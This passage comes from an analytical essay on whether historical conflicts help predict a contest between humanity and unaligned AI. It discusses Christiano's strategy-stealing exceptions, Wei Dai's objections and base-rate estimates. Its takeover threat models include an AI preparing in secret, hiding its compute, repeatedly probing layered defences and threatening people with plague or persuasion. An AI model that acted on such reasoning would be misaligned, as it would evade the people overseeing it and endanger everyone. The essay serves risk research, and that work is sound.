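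Most challengers in the historical cases had to act openly. Cortés landed on a beach, and Canon sold its machines to Kasper's customers. But an AI could prepare in secret, and an incumbent that does not know about a contest commits no resources to it. Under the ratio form of the contest formula, a side that commits nothing loses, however much it owns.

A self-improving AI might hide, as guerrillas do. But guerrillas depend on the people around them, which gives their opponents something to attack or win over. An AI would need chips and electricity instead. It might have to hire or persuade some people at first, but it would not need a population that supported its cause. Its need for chips could also limit it, because large data centres are hard to hide.

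The insurgents who beat great powers wanted to govern a country, but a challenger that only wanted to destroy would not need to hold territory. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether aligned AI could protect people from hostile AI capable of taking over the world. It recommends several imperfect layers of defence, but finds the balance between offence and defence uncertain enough that the threat might remain even if developers solved alignment.

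Suppose there are four independent layers of defense, and each stops 70% of attacks. Only 0.8% of attacks (0.3<sup>4</sup>) get through all four, but a challenger that can try 100 times has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Real defenders would learn from failed attacks, which would lower that chance, but one flaw might also weaken several layers together. An AI that wanted to use the world's resources would have a reason for restraint, because it would need people to run power stations and chip factories until it could replace them.

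### Christiano's exceptions

Unlike an unaligned AI, an aligned AI also has people to protect. Many of the eleven exceptions in *The strategy-stealing assumption* come from this burden.

| Exception | What a human majority may be unable to copy or prevent | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | If capable AI always has its own goals, building it serves those goals | the most important |
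| Value drift over generations | People cannot make their descendants share their values | a much smaller worry than other kinds of drift |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions that chase short-term measures may outcompete those that serve people | real, but less worrying than AI |
| Human fragility | An AI can threaten people with a plague or wreck their environment | an extreme defence would work, but he thinks it almost certainly unnecessary |
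| Persuasion as fragility | A rival can change what people want | could become a huge liability |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to sell than others | more important than fragility, because it matters before AI is powerful |
| Bargaining | A minority can threaten to destroy everything | could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Some agents accept risks of catastrophe that others refuse | probably not a big deal |
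| Coordination | AIs with simple goals can combine them more easily | probably not a big problem |
| Simulations | Many civilisations like ours may exist inside computers, with unclear effects on strategy | no obvious harm to the assumption |
| Other preferences | People spend resources on things other than long-run influence | probably small, but he is not confident |

Christiano calls value drift the most obvious and important way that strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes for the future had little hope of making later generations carry them out. Christiano worries about value drift less now, partly because he thinks machines may well make most decisions within 60 years, and handing control to a new generation would then be optional.

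People are fragile and can be persuaded, which makes them a weak point for their own AI. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its user wants, a rival can kill the user or change the user's mind without defeating the AI. Christiano thinks people could respond by putting some humans in cold storage and reviving them later, or by talking to others only in tightly controlled conditions. Most people would be very unhappy living that way, so an AI that serves them may have to leave them exposed to attack and manipulation.

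Christiano gives an example of bargaining in which 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the majority has no equivalent threat. In another example, about differing preferences, he imagines an AI with 1% of resources that spends everything on long-run influence while humans, with the other 99%, spend a tenth of theirs. The AI would then account for 1 of the 10.9 units spent, or about 9%. He considers this a one-time advantage, which the majority might offset by taxing savers.

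Lukas Finnveden, a reader of the post, sorted most of the list into three categories: some goals are easier to pursue than others, people want things besides influence, and the total to be divided is not fixed. The last conflicts with Taylor's theorem, which assumes that players divide one unit that nobody can destroy. For example, a small group that expects 1% of the future gets only 1% of the benefit of preventing a disaster, so it can save its resources while the majority spends its own on safety.

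Readers who accepted most of these exceptions still disagreed about what they implied. Christiano keeps the assumption as a default and examines how it might fail, while another reader thought the exceptions made it almost entirely false. The list cannot resolve this disagreement because it contains few numbers and because some of its largest items, such as bargaining, could be either minor or decisive.

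### Wei Dai's objections

Dai argued that an AI cannot both defer to its users and plan as well as an AI that defers to nobody. Users make mistakes, and a deferential AI goes along with mistakes that an unaligned rival can exploit. Users may not even recognise which resources matter, such as a technology that takes years to develop. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. The player may know that the opponent is taking better positions, but cannot stop it without letting his own AI choose every move solely to win.

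Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as making money and staying in control of it, rather than narrow instructions such as starting a car company. He said the AI would pursue these wishes with everything an unaligned AI knows about useful resources, and would not need to watch its rival. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of board games in which both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

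Dai answered that an unaligned AI plans for a fixed goal, so an aligned AI that has no fixed goal cannot follow the same procedure. Christiano said the aligned AI would look for a strategy that helps with many different goals, and that the assumption is the claim that this works just as well as planning for one fixed goal. They did not resolve the disagreement. History offers only a partial comparison. Ministers have often relied on generals who knew more than they did, but those generals were human and could usually explain their plans.

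Dai also raised objections beyond the original list. He pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that such people have an advantage. Dai also suggested that an unaligned AI might run computations that suffer, either because they are useful or because humane rivals would refuse to copy them. Christiano was not sure that an AI could deliberately make its strategy impossible to copy.

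Other readers noted that some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. For example, it is too late to copy "shoot first" once an opponent has fired. Christiano's argument doesn't rely on copying after the event, but it does require the majority to be able and willing to act first. In a summary of the post for other researchers, Rohin Shah thought that humans with 99% of resources, aligned AI and no infighting would probably keep their share. He was less sure how they would reach that position, because he mostly worried that people would deploy AI before solving alignment.

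### Sending Germany back to 1910

History can also mislead if we treat a lead in technology as a fixed amount of power. Kokotajlo compared countries using the rating system for chess players, in which a 400-point advantage gives about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back in time, would be about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He used this guess to support his claim that a 30-year lead could be enough for world conquest.

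A reader objected that Germany's power depended on trade and supplies that did not exist in 1910. The reader argued that Germany had too little fuel and ammunition in store to complete the conquest, and that 1910 industry could not have made enough good fuel and steel to keep its army moving. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed and then used the industry there, or adapted its own economy within a year or two. He then conceded that the reader might be right. The 1940 campaign lasted only six weeks, which supports his reply for France but not for the rest of the world.

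The same reader cited the American invasion of Afghanistan, where the defenders' most serious weapons dated from the war that ended in 1989. Despite this very wide technological gap, the United States did not achieve its political aims. Kokotajlo agreed about the case but did not know what it implied for AI.

An AI far ahead of its time would also depend on chips, electricity and machines that the rest of the economy supplies. This would weaken any sudden leader, but it would weaken an unaligned challenger with 1% of the world's resources more than incumbents who own the factories.

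### How much a base rate can tell us

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past data cannot provide a reliable estimate of this risk. An insurer can predict a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but advanced AI has no such group of similar cases. One response is to use a doubtful comparison but give it only partial weight.

In Arreguín-Toft's data on unequal wars, the stronger side won 71.5% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that a contest with unaligned AI would resemble those wars, and the incumbent's chance of winning is q if it would not, then the incumbent's overall chance of winning is 0.3 × 71.5% + 0.7 × q. Since q might be anything from 20% to 90%, this estimate runs from about 35% to about 84%.

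| Chance that AI resembles past wars | Lowest estimate (q = 20%) | Highest estimate (q = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 88% |
| 30% | 35% | 84% |
| 50% | 46% | 81% |
| 80% | 61% | 75% |

At 30%, the historical data only narrow the range from 70 percentage points to 49. Better data would not help much. Using only the wars of 1950 to 1999, in which the stronger side won 48.8%, lowers both ends of the range by about 7 points. Differences of opinion about q, for which there are no data, change the result about seven times as much.

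Winning these wars is also only a rough proxy for staying in power. Great powers usually survived their defeats, so the win rate understates how often they kept their position. If only one defeat in ten had cost the stronger side its position, it would have kept it in 97% of the wars. But an incumbent who lost to an unaligned AI might never recover, and might have to win many times. A side with a 71.5% chance of winning each contest has only a 19% chance of winning five in a row. The resource ratios in many of those wars were also far below 99 to 1.

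### The case for using history anyway

Without historical cases, people can only reason about systems that nobody has seen. Historians still disagree about the causes of well-documented events, so reasoning about an unprecedented one is unlikely to be more reliable. Critics of arguments about AI risk add that someone can dismiss any precedent by imagining a more capable AI, and no evidence could then change their mind. But precedents can't refute a new mechanism, since past machines never did research. The best defence of history is that it shows how particular mechanisms work, so one can ask whether each would still operate with self-improving AI.

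Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, similarly recommend asking where a technology acts, by what principle and through what mechanism. They criticise "gestalt analogies", such as calling AI the new printing press, because these don't specify which property the two technologies share. They also distinguish consequences of the mechanism itself from those that depend on people's choices. For example, printing inevitably produced identical copies, but it split the Catholic Church only with the help of translators and sympathetic princes.

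Comparing AI to *Dreadnought* could likewise mean that AI devalues old assets, that rivals will soon copy it, or that whoever builds the most will win. Each of these claims needs separate evidence. By the test Qadri and colleagues propose, how easily a model's weights can be copied follows from the technology, but how often thieves get them depends on security.

A historical case can be useful for thinking about AI without closely resembling it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds three such uses: providing concepts such as deterrence, showing what can fail, and making bold proposals easier to discuss. For example, one of the works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 plan for international control of dangerous nuclear work as an attempt to make the American lead permanent, so rivals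 may also reject AI agreements that lock in one country's advantage. Another finds that Soviet spying defeated even the secrecy of Los Alamos, and warns developers not to postpone safety work in the hope that a secret lead will give them time.

Hatz included only works that drew recommendations from the nuclear case, so the review shows how researchers use the analogy but not whether their advice is sound. Hatz also notes that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can replay under different conditions.

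Some policy papers use an analogy partly because it is convenient. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no analogy fits AI perfectly. It uses the nuclear one because the stakes are comparable, hostile superpowers have a long record of nuclear agreements, and AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. The last reason makes the argument easier to follow but does not make the comparison more accurate. RAND relies less on any single analogy, comparing AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as well as nuclear technology.

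*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) questions the kind of precedent policymakers choose, arguing that existing policies fail because they treat AI as an instrument, when AI systems also shape society in ways nobody fully predicts or controls. In the histories of warships and atomic bombs, the owners competed with each other, not with their weapons. These histories are therefore better guides to rivalry between AI developers than to a contest between people and their own AI.
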